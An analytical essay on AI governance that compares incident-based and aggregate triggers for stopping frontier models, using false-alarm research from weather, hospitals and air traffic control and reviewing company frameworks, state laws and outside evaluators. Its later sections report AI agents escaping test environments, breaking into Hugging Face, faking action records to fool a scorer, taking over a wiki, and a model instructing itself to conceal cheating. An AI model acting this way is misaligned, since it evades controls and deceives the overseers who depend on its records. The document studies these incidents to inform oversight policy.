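Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. To estimate p from experience, researchers would need many advanced models that were later confirmed to be aligned. To measure how many dangerous models each trigger catches, they would need a similar collection of those.

There are too few frontier models to measure the false-alarm rate precisely, though it looks easier to measure than the miss rate because most current models have presumably not been dangerous enough to justify stopping them. If a trigger's true false-alarm rate is 1 percent, there is an 82 percent chance that 20 safe models in a row will fail to meet it. If the rate is 5 percent, the chance is still 36 percent. Stopping a model also removes the best opportunity to learn whether it was dangerous. Weather forecasters do not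 have this problem, because people's response to a tornado warning does not affect whether a tornado touches down.

Even in weather forecasting, people disagree about what counts as a false alarm. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked 804 Americans to define the term. About 41 percent described a reasonable warning that did not come true, while 35 percent described a warning that nobody should have given. An AI developer and its critics could likewise disagree about whether an alarm was false if a model broke into a system but did no damage.

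The cost of a false alarm is also hard to measure in AI. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, time worth $2.7 billion a year. There seems to be no comparable public figure for a stopped training run. The nearest evidence comes from OpenAI's slowdown after the Hugging Face breach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports delays to research and expanded monitoring, which adds about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored activity. Both resulted from a real incident, and they include security work the company probably needed to do anyway.

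M is harder still, partly because M and F fall on different people. The developer bears most of the cost of a false alarm, while the public would bear most of the cost of a catastrophe. Suppose a miss harms society 20 times as much as a false alarm, but the developer expects to bear only a tenth of that harm. M is then 20F for society and 2F for the developer. Society should prefer the aggregate trigger even at a 40 percent response rate, while the developer should prefer the incident trigger even at full response. Roulston and Smith point out that a forecaster who issues a yes-or-no warning has already made an assumption about the recipients' costs. A developer that chooses its own trigger also makes an assumption about costs, and probably uses its own.

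### What false alarms do to later response

In the example, a developer that builds four major models a year would see the aggregate trigger met about every 14 months and the incident trigger met about every six years. The first alarm from the aggregate trigger would have a 63 percent chance of being false, and the first three would have a one in four chance of all being false. Israel's earthquake warning system began with a false alarm. Its first public alert, in October 2024, was for a planned military explosion, according to Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner in *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert*.

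Whether people then ignore later alarms, the "cry wolf" effect, is a question for evidence from other fields, and the findings conflict.

#### Tornado warnings

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used a regression on US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare places with different false-alarm ratios, meaning the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher, with other factors held constant. False alarms and warning lead times had roughly equal effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives simply by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

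Deaths are a good outcome to study because nobody has to remember or report them accurately. But Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so they could only infer that false alarms had made people ignore warnings. Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had done, in telephone interviews within a few weeks of 17 weather events between 2008 and 2010. Their regression implies that the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower when a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher.

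Respondents didn't seem to know how common false alarms were, however. About 65 percent rated their frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although most of the areas had false alarm ratios above 50 percent. These ratings also did not predict what people did. If people were not consciously counting false alarms, it is unclear why they responded to them, and some other difference between the counties may explain part of the result. Only 11 percent of the households sampled took part, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution.

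*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm ratio nor its number of tornado warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act. But the average ratio was about 88 percent, and roughly 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. Because so few counties had low ratios, the surveys may have had little chance of detecting a difference.

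Tornadoes are a useful comparison for dangerous models because any given household rarely meets one and taking shelter is disruptive. But a household has only minutes to decide and usually cannot check the forecaster's evidence, while a board can take days and ask to see the transcripts. We therefore can't infer much about boards from the size of the tornado effect, and these studies disagree too much for us to safely assume any particular size.

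#### Hospital alarms

Nurses are experts, but they face far more alarms than any board. Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, during which 5,070 alarms sounded (*Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, 2015). Among alarms about a patient's condition, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward required no action. When no clinician was in the room, nurses responded more slowly to potentially critical alarms if the same patient had set off more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. The sample was too small to adjust for workload, so the nurses may have been slower because they were busier.

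A larger study, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms*, covered 38 nurses, 551 hours and 11,745 alarms, only 50 of which required action. This time the number of recent unnecessary alarms was not associated with response time, but nurses took about 15 percent longer to respond with each hour of their shift. Tiredness may therefore explain some of the slow responses that look like distrust of the alarms.

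Staff may also keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms even when alarms are frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) recorded 396,011 alarms in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed high-severity alarms in 11 seconds, and an extra 128 alarms an hour added one second to that time. For low-severity alarms, about five extra alarms an hour added one second.

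These findings probably apply better to a developer's on-call staff, such as those who assessed OpenAI's security alert in June, than to its board. A board that sees one alarm a year may be sceptical, but it will not be fatigued by frequent alarms. An aggregate trigger would depend on the on-call staff to pass evidence upwards.

#### Experts who can check for themselves

Air traffic controllers are closer to AI developers in one respect, because they can compare an alarm with their own understanding of the situation. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined 495 alerts that two aircraft were getting too close. About 45 percent were false, and the share ranged from 28 to 58 percent between control centres. Centres with more false alerts had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the study found no evidence that controllers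 there ignored true alerts or responded late. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

A developer can also check an alert by reading the model's logs and reasoning, although the model may have altered them. But a developer may save a profitable model by treating a true alert as false, whereas controllers gain nothing by doing so. The study also provides no evidence about what happens when almost every alert is false. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a system in West Africa where experts classified 313 of 315 alerts over 11 months as false. If 1 percent of models are dangerous, about 95 percent of an aggregate trigger's alerts would be false, which is closer to the rate in the West African system than in the American one.

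People can respond less to repeated warnings even when false alarms are not the cause. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to study more than 3,000 air-raid alerts. People moved quickly towards safety early in the war but much less so by the summer of 2022. The researchers found that neither changes in where people sheltered nor the accuracy of the alerts explained the decline. The response was weakest where people had spent a long time under alert, which suggests fatigue. They estimate that another 8 to 15 percent of civilian casualties in the later periods could have been avoided if people had kept responding as they did at first. Similarly, people could respond less to an AI risk rating that stays high for months while work continues, even if the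 rating is correct.

None of these studies involves a small group that has to pay a very large cost, faces the question rarely, and profits if the alarm turns out to be false. OpenAI is a partial exception. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the company paused training again in September after its agents escaped a test environment again. The first expensive pause evidently didn't make the company unwilling to pause again. But the first alarm had been real, so this case can't show what a developer would do after a false one.

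#### A higher threshold can catch more

If false alarms reduce later response, a stricter trigger may catch more of the dangerous models in practice. Roulston and Smith model this effect by making the response rate depend on the forecaster's threshold, the probability at which the forecaster issues a warning. In the simplest version of their model, all forecast probabilities from 0 to 100 percent are equally common and the response rate equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns at 20 percent gets a 20 percent response. When protection costs almost nothing compared with the loss, the standard rule is to warn at almost any probability, but in this version the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58 percent. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a threshold of 60 percent for early warnings of severe weather.

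The same thing can happen with the aggregate trigger. Suppose the drafters make it stricter, so that it flags 55 percent of dangerous models instead of 80, and 5 percent of safe models instead of 15. If developers find the stricter version more credible and act on it 60 percent of the time instead of 40, they stop 33 dangerous models and 27 safe ones, compared with 32 dangerous models and 54 safe ones under the original. The stricter version is better on both counts, although it is less sensitive.

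Roulston and Smith found that raising the threshold reduced average costs by less than 5 percent when confident forecasts were rare and people were very intolerant of false alarms. Such people respond only when they are nearly certain, and the evidence is seldom strong enough to make them so. If AI developers are like this, changing the threshold will achieve little unless something else makes them respond more often.

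### What a false alarm costs in AI

A false alarm in AI has four main costs, and they fall on different people.

| Cost | Who mainly bears it | Whether it can be made good |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The developer, its users and its own safety researchers | Mostly, once work resumes |
| Lost revenue and competitive position | The developer, and the public if a less careful rival gains | Revenue partly, a lost lead perhaps not |
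| Loss of belief in later warnings | Anyone who relies on the trigger | Slowly, and only if later warnings prove right |
| Pressure to loosen the trigger | The public | Only if someone restores the old trigger |

The delay a trigger causes depends on what it stops and for how long. Under OpenAI's new procedure, teams are to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false positive. Pausing one test for an afternoon does little harm, so even weak evidence can justify it under the decision rule. Ending a major training run needs much stronger evidence, unless the stakes are extreme. A broad stop can also interrupt the research that would show whether the alarm was false. OpenAI had to move paused work to more secure systems before restarting it, and Help Net Security reports that the company gave priority to safety and alignment work. In Outlook Business'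 *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*, Mia Glaese of OpenAI accepted that higher safety standards could affect the pace of development.

A false alarm can lose the developer revenue, but it does the public very little harm if customers move to an equally careful rival. If the rival is less careful, the false alarm harms the public by slowing the safer company and helping the more dangerous one. If the leading companies are as close together as Amodei thinks, a pause of a month or two could use up much of a company's lead. Most of this harm would disappear if all the leading developers stopped together.

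People can stop believing warnings even when the warnings were justified. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy tells the villagers that there is a 5 percent chance of a wolf. They find no wolf, conclude that his probabilities were wrong, and call him an alarmist. The aggregate trigger in the example may provoke the same reaction, because it is wrong 63 percent of the time even when it works as designed. False alarms would only have to cut its response rate from 40 percent to 34 for it to lose its lead over the incident trigger in the number of dangerous models caught.

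A developer could reduce the loss of trust from false alarms by publishing their expected share before anyone invokes the trigger and explaining each false alarm afterwards. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that transparency can reduce scepticism about warnings and the agencies that issue them. That advice concerns natural hazards, where the agency has no stake in whether the public believes it was right. A developer does have a stake when it explains why its own alarm was false, so outsiders would want to see the evidence.

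Pressure to loosen a trigger, or make it harder to meet, is not always bad. US tornado forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. They now miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover, but Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. In the worked example, assuming developers always kept their promises, the original aggregate trigger would be better than the stricter version only if M exceeded 3.6F.

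The weather service, however, publishes enough data for other people to debate whether it chose the right threshold. If an AI developer loosens a trigger after a false alarm, the public would struggle to tell whether it corrected a bad rule or escaped an inconvenient one, because nobody can estimate the error rates before or after the change. This consequence also lasts longer than the others, because a delay affects only one model, while a looser trigger applies to every later one, including models that are more capable of doing harm.

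### When a miss cannot be undone

The main argument for accepting false alarms is that a developer can restart a training run, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. On this view, M is so much larger than F that the costs above hardly matter. If a miss cost $100 billion, the figure in Karnofsky's tripwire criteria, and a false alarm cost $1 billion (an invented figure), M would be 100F, far above the 9.2F at which the aggregate trigger becomes the better choice in the example.

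But the same reasoning soon makes the trigger unnecessary. With M at 100F and p at 10 percent, the decision rule is to stop whenever the likelihood ratio is above 0.09. Even a test result ten times as probable from a safe model as from a dangerous one would not justify continuing. The example of 1,000 models leads to the same conclusion. Stopping all of them produces a loss of 900F, because 900 are safe. Relying on the aggregate trigger produces a loss of 135F from false alarms and 20M from misses, so stopping everything produces a smaller loss once M exceeds about 38F. That threshold falls to about 12F if developers act on only 40 percent of met triggers.

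Critics of the argument reply that extreme stakes would justify stopping on almost any evidence, or on none. Some people accept that conclusion, and Soares, who wants developers to back off, presumably would too. Anyone who wants developers to continue until a trigger is met has to reject one of the inputs to the calculation behind it.

The value of p is the easiest assumption to reject. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous and M is still 100F, the rule requires a likelihood ratio of about 10. In the example, meeting the incident trigger is strong enough evidence, with a ratio of 30, but meeting the aggregate trigger is not, with a ratio of about 5.3. Evidence therefore still matters when the harm is enormous, if the danger is improbable enough. But the decision then depends on whether the chance of danger is 10 percent or 0.1 percent, which nobody can currently measure.

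Stopping may also prevent only part of the harm. If rivals are building similar models, one developer stopping might avert only 5 percent of the expected damage, so an M of 100F would count as 5F in its decision. The aggregate trigger would then be better only if the developer acted on at least 48 percent of the alarms, more than the 40 percent assumed above. The less effect stopping alone has, the more a developer's choice of trigger depends on what other developers have promised.

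Finally, F rises with the length of the stop. The calculation treats 900 false alarms as 900 times as bad as one, but stopping every model would also deprive people of whatever good the technology could do, including in medicine and science. Some losses from a false alarm are hard to reverse too, such as a lead that passes to a less careful company, so irreversibility is a better argument for a short pause than for a permanent withdrawal. A short pause can give the developer time to find out whether the alarm is false, and leaves it free to continue if it is.

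## Whether a commitment is believed and who can enforce it

A developer that makes a promise about its own models usually writes the trigger, gathers the evidence, interprets both, and can change the promise's wording later. At each step it can avoid an unwelcome result without openly breaking the promise. Outsiders who know this will discount the promise unless someone else can see the evidence and make the developer act.

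### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the best-documented history. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

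Later revisions made some of the promises easier to keep. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed testing. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, for the first time, and amended a footnote so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Outsiders can't rely much on a standard that Anthropic can narrow in the month it takes effect, even though Anthropic published both changes and both may have been sensible.

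Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He writes that the three original goals were to push companies to build safeguards quickly, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal, but accepts that Anthropic is responsible for giving the impression that it was. METR's original proposal also allowed a careful developer to continue if rivals pressed ahead regardless, provided it told its employees, its board and governments that continuing was no longer safe.

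Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked best when the target was hard but achievable. It helped Anthropic make its models resist jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) on weapons topics, which needed work from many departments with other priorities. The next level would have required protecting model weights against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to do that in time except by pausing, potentially for years, or taking measures with much the same effect.

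Finding that a model had crossed the line would therefore have been extremely damaging to the company and, in Karnofsky's view, of little benefit to the public. He reports "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls, but his account is an insider's testimony that a severe promised action can distort judgment about whether the trigger has been met. The same problem would apply at least as strongly to an aggregate trigger for misalignment.

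He also describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He thinks a company that stopped alone in that zone would mostly look as if it were raising a false alarm.

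thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Other critics go further and consider the whole approach a failure. In their view nobody produced clear enough tests to supply the "ifs", the few companies that wrote real "thens" came to regret them, and the effort should have gone into laws that slow AI development directly.

Defenders reply that attempts to slow AI directly have achieved even less, and that the company frameworks influenced legislation. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that built on them. But Karnofsky concedes that no law has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. Governments adopted the duty to publish a framework but left out the promise to stop, which supports the critics on the most important point here.

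Karnofsky also predicted that no frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. OpenAI's slowdown in the summer of 2026 is a partial counterexample, since the company attributed it partly to a capability threshold in its framework. Anthropic's six-week delay in November is not a counterexample, because no published condition required it.

### What the frameworks now promise about misalignment

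Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, has an entry for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings. It applies once people rely heavily on AI systems with extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The developer should then "make a strong argument" that the systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The argument can combine limits on the models' capabilities, restrictions on their access, monitoring, and evidence about their propensities.

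That is an aggregate judgment, but Anthropic offers it as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic itself promises that its regular risk reports will describe the state of its models and the level of risk. It expects to meet the recommendation but does not guarantee that it will.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses misalignment mainly through the safeguards it requires for sufficiently capable models. A reviewer writing when this version appeared (*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*) welcomed its attention to misaligned models inside the company, but found almost nothing about how much assurance the safeguards must provide and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework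 because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*).

One criterion in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) is whether a model is aware enough of its situation, and able enough to evade oversight, that without further safeguards Google could not rule out the model undermining human control.

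| Framework | What brings the misalignment provisions into play | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability and access, then an overall argument about sabotage | Aggregate in form, with no duty to stop |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability in a tracked category | Neither |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability for stealth and situational awareness | Neither |

A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would therefore not, by itself, have obliged any of the three to withdraw a model.

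#### A promise that depends on being ahead

In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic also makes some if-then commitments that depend on what its competitors do. One applies if Anthropic has developed or is about to develop a "highly capable" model, meaning one past its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The commitment lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

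The first half of that condition may be close to being met. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had reached the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". The report on its Mythos 5.2 model, dated the day before, concluded with some uncertainty that this model had not reached it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The second half requires clear evidence about what rivals are building in private. While the leading companies remain within a few months of one another, Anthropic can nearly always say that it lacks such evidence.

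The threshold also shows that a number may not settle whether a trigger has been met. One way to reach it is for AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research and estimated that benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The threshold of 2 falls within that interval, so the same data could support either answer. METR thought the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold, almost four months before Anthropic made its own determination.

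thezvi observes that Anthropic's definitions of its risk thresholds have changed from simple statements to more detailed ones. More detail makes a clause easier to apply only if people can measure what it describes.

### Rules and standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes the two by when the law gets its content. A rule such as "do not exceed 55 miles an hour" settles what is allowed beforehand, while a standard such as "do not drive at an unreasonable speed" leaves a court to settle it afterwards. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to investigate and decide in advance, but standards take more work to apply, because drivers, their advisers and judges must each work out what the words require.

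Let W be the cost of writing a provision, A the cost of applying it once, and n the number of times people apply it. The rule is cheaper overall if:

> n > (W_rule − W_standard) / (A_standard − A_rule)

Suppose a precise clause takes 500 more hours to write than a vague one and saves 20 hours each time somebody applies it. The precise clause is worth writing if people will apply it more than 25 times.

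An incident trigger is close to a rule, and an aggregate trigger is close to a standard. On a simple reading, Kaplow's analysis favours the aggregate trigger for AI, because dangerous models are presumably rare and each may go wrong differently. Rapid change also favours the aggregate trigger, because a clause that needs rewriting every few months has little time to be used enough to justify the work of drafting it. Anthropic, for example, issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

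But n is larger than the number of catastrophes, or even of serious incidents, because employees apply the clause whenever they decide whether an alert matters. OpenAI's on-call staff made such a decision on 27 June and let the run continue. A precise clause could have required them to stop the run if supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages, and they would not have needed to assess the model's alignment that evening.

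Kaplow's comparison also assumes a court with no stake in the result. A developer that applies its own standard already knows which model it would have to stop and how much money that would cost. The pressure Karnofsky describes is a further drawback of applying a standard, and it could easily outweigh the savings from not writing a rule. The case for a vague clause is much stronger if someone outside the company applies it.

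However, precise rules invite gaming. A developer bound by the clause about unauthorised access could give its agents broad permission in advance, so that fewer of their actions count as unauthorised. It could also have a contractor run the riskiest tests and treat any break-in as the contractor's responsibility. The way companies classify incidents already affects what they report. OpenAI officials knew in the spring of 2026 that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company later said that the takeover was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

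A standard such as "act against any serious sign of misalignment" would cover the wiki, but the developer could argue that the sign was not serious. Kaplow's analysis suggests a partial remedy. Once a court has ruled on a standard, later cases can follow the ruling, and the standard becomes more like a rule. If an independent body published its reasons each time it assessed an AI incident, developers would gradually find it harder to dispute whether the next one was serious. That would take many published cases, and dangerous incidents might differ from all of them.

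### Who could hold a developer to its word

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can judge | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | What executives pass on, and any review it orders | Either kind of trigger, if well advised | An immediate stop |
| Regulator | Reports and audits the law requires | Mainly whether the developer reported and followed its own framework | Fines, and in the EU withdrawal of a model |
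| Court | Evidence the parties can obtain | Particular events more easily than degrees of risk | Penalties, damages or orders, usually after harm |
| Public | Whatever the developer, victims or journalists publish | Visible events | Nothing directly |

#### The board

A board has the strongest power and can act on any evidence, but what it learns depends on the executives. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out and interpreting the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that oversees the company, receive the report and the decision afterwards. The report needs their approval only if the company's case for continuing depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway.

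Several provisions give directors other sources of information. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted risk report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and a report about the officer must reach at least one board member. The trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether the company followed its procedures, but it would not assess whether a rating of "low" was right.

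An incident trigger makes it easier for a director to challenge the executives, because one question of fact may be enough. To challenge an aggregate judgment, the director has to disagree with the company's experts about evidence those experts selected. In either case, the facts must reach the board. OpenAI's early signals in May and June did not reach even the leaders who handled the July outage.

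#### Regulators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to making a company's promise enforceable. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Because developers must comply with what they publish, they have a reason to promise less. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Calvin, in the criticisms collected by thezvi, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defended the separate document as necessary for flexibility.

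OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes a risk tier for loss of control and a procedure for reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI describes it as applying relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific legal obligations, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. A regulator may therefore be able to enforce only the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

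SB 53 also requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four ways. Three require that harm has already occurred. The fourth covers a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring". The deception counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

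The fourth definition combines an incident trigger with an aggregate one. It requires that a model deceived its developer, which is an event, and that the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which depends on everything else known about the model. The law also sets a high threshold for catastrophe of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

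The Hugging Face incident would clearly fail the first three definitions. Nobody was hurt, the financial damage was small, and there is no sign that the agents stole OpenAI's model weights. The fourth is arguable at every step:

- The agents evaded OpenAI's controls and faked some records of their actions, which looks like deception. But they mostly wanted to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI saw little evidence that they tried to mislead its staff. A lawyer could argue that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitor.
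- The attack took place during an evaluation. That evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, however, and deceiving OpenAI was no part of the task, so the exclusion probably does not apply.
- OpenAI itself called the incident a warning shot, and Amodei argued that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. The company could answer that this concerns future models and that the research model no longer posed a risk once it had been shut down.

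The incident plausibly meets the definition, but a developer that wanted to avoid reporting it could make a respectable argument at each step. One of the cases OpenAI published in September meets the first part more clearly. During training, an unreleased model left itself instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal its cheating. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports 27 instances of summaries edited in this way. But nothing broke and nobody was harmed, so it is harder to argue that the behaviour demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. The judgment about risk can therefore exclude the kind of early evidence that a trigger for misalignment needs.

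New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, which carries penalties.

| Law or code | Deadline for reporting | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
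| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and announced it the next day, before any of these deadlines. The definition of discovery matters more than the deadlines. If California's reporting period had started when employees first saw unauthorised internet access in late May, and if that access had counted as a reportable incident, a report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the breach.

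The American fines are small compared with the cost of stopping a major training run. The European fine could be much larger, at €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The European Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. That power might not help with a research model that was never on the market.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company had searched its logs or escalated an alert, which an incident report might not reveal. But an annual audit would usually come too late to stop a particular model. The breach, for example, came about 60 days after the first message on the agents' board.

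#### Courts

A court can order a company to hand over documents, so it has better access than the public, but it still has to find a legal duty before it can enforce a commitment. A statement in a voluntary policy is usually not a contract with the public, particularly if the company has reserved the right to change it. Anthropic's threshold determination has stronger legal backing because it appears in a filing to investors, where a false statement can bring liability. But investors' right to sue over what the company told them does not create a duty to stop a model.

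Someone harmed by a model could also argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care, and might use an ignored internal trigger as evidence. In passages quoted by thezvi, Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation. Such a case would be easier to make with a breached incident trigger than with a disputed risk rating. But it would normally begin after the harm, too late for a commitment meant to provide lead time.

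#### The public

Public pressure works mainly through embarrassment, which Karnofsky counted on when he helped develop such policies. He now thinks most of the old policy's force came from inside Anthropic, where staff knew that leaders publicly supported a goal and that endangering it would meet resistance. But he also expects outsiders to compare companies' actual risk reports, which would push companies to write good ones. Few people will compare them in detail. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) puts the length of that report at 186 pages. Outsiders also could not have found an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters, which the company itself had not noticed earlier. The same article describes how Anthropic's assessment of one biological and chemical risk worsened after it disclosed the gap.

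OpenAI's reporting scheme, introduced on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, has a similar limit. Any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives targets of six business days for cases that are ready to disclose and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, with no fixed timetable for complex ones. The Hugging Face incident would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The public therefore has no deadline for the cases most likely to justify stopping a model.

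### Trusting a judgment through an evaluator

Embedded evaluators could make an aggregate trigger more credible without making it more legible. Outsiders still could not check the evidence, but they could ask whether someone with access to it and no stake in the answer agreed with the company.

The value of that agreement depends on how often the evaluator would withhold it. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. The developer would describe a safe model as low-risk 99 percent of the time and, through error or self-interest, would describe a dangerous one the same way 80 percent of the time. Its assurance lowers the probability of danger only to about 8 percent. An independent evaluator who would endorse 90 percent of safe models and 20 percent of dangerous ones lowers it to about 2.4 percent with an endorsement. If the evaluator fears losing access and would endorse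 60 percent of dangerous models, an endorsement lowers the probability only to about 7 percent, little better than the developer's assurance. These figures are invented, but they show why independence matters as much as access.

Evaluators have already had considerable access. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data for its 11-week investigation. METR learned of three unreleased models whose training runs ended between July and October, and it used interviews and informal polls of employees about how much AI had sped up their work. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material, which would at least let readers tell when an endorsement is incomplete.

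By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators under the commitment Amodei made in September. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry. thezvi thinks the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI are excellent but that neither company is providing the full "employee-like access" it promised. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has intellectual property to protect, and sharing everything is expensive and inconvenient.

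The main objection is that the developer can choose the evaluator, limit what it sees and decline to invite it back. An evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill may soften its criticism, and METR has acknowledged making some concessions to protect its working relationships. But METR has also been candid. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from earlier in 2026, said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic still gave METR high-level access again that autumn. One unwelcome review therefore did not end the relationship, although METR had not demanded that Anthropic stop a profitable model.

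Anthropic's policy tries to limit the problem by barring outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company and by saying that their organisations should not depend entirely on AI developers for income. Reviewers have 30 days to comment publicly and may criticise Anthropic freely as long as they protect confidential information. But a full review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge the risk for themselves. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, although the trust can demand a review in other cases.

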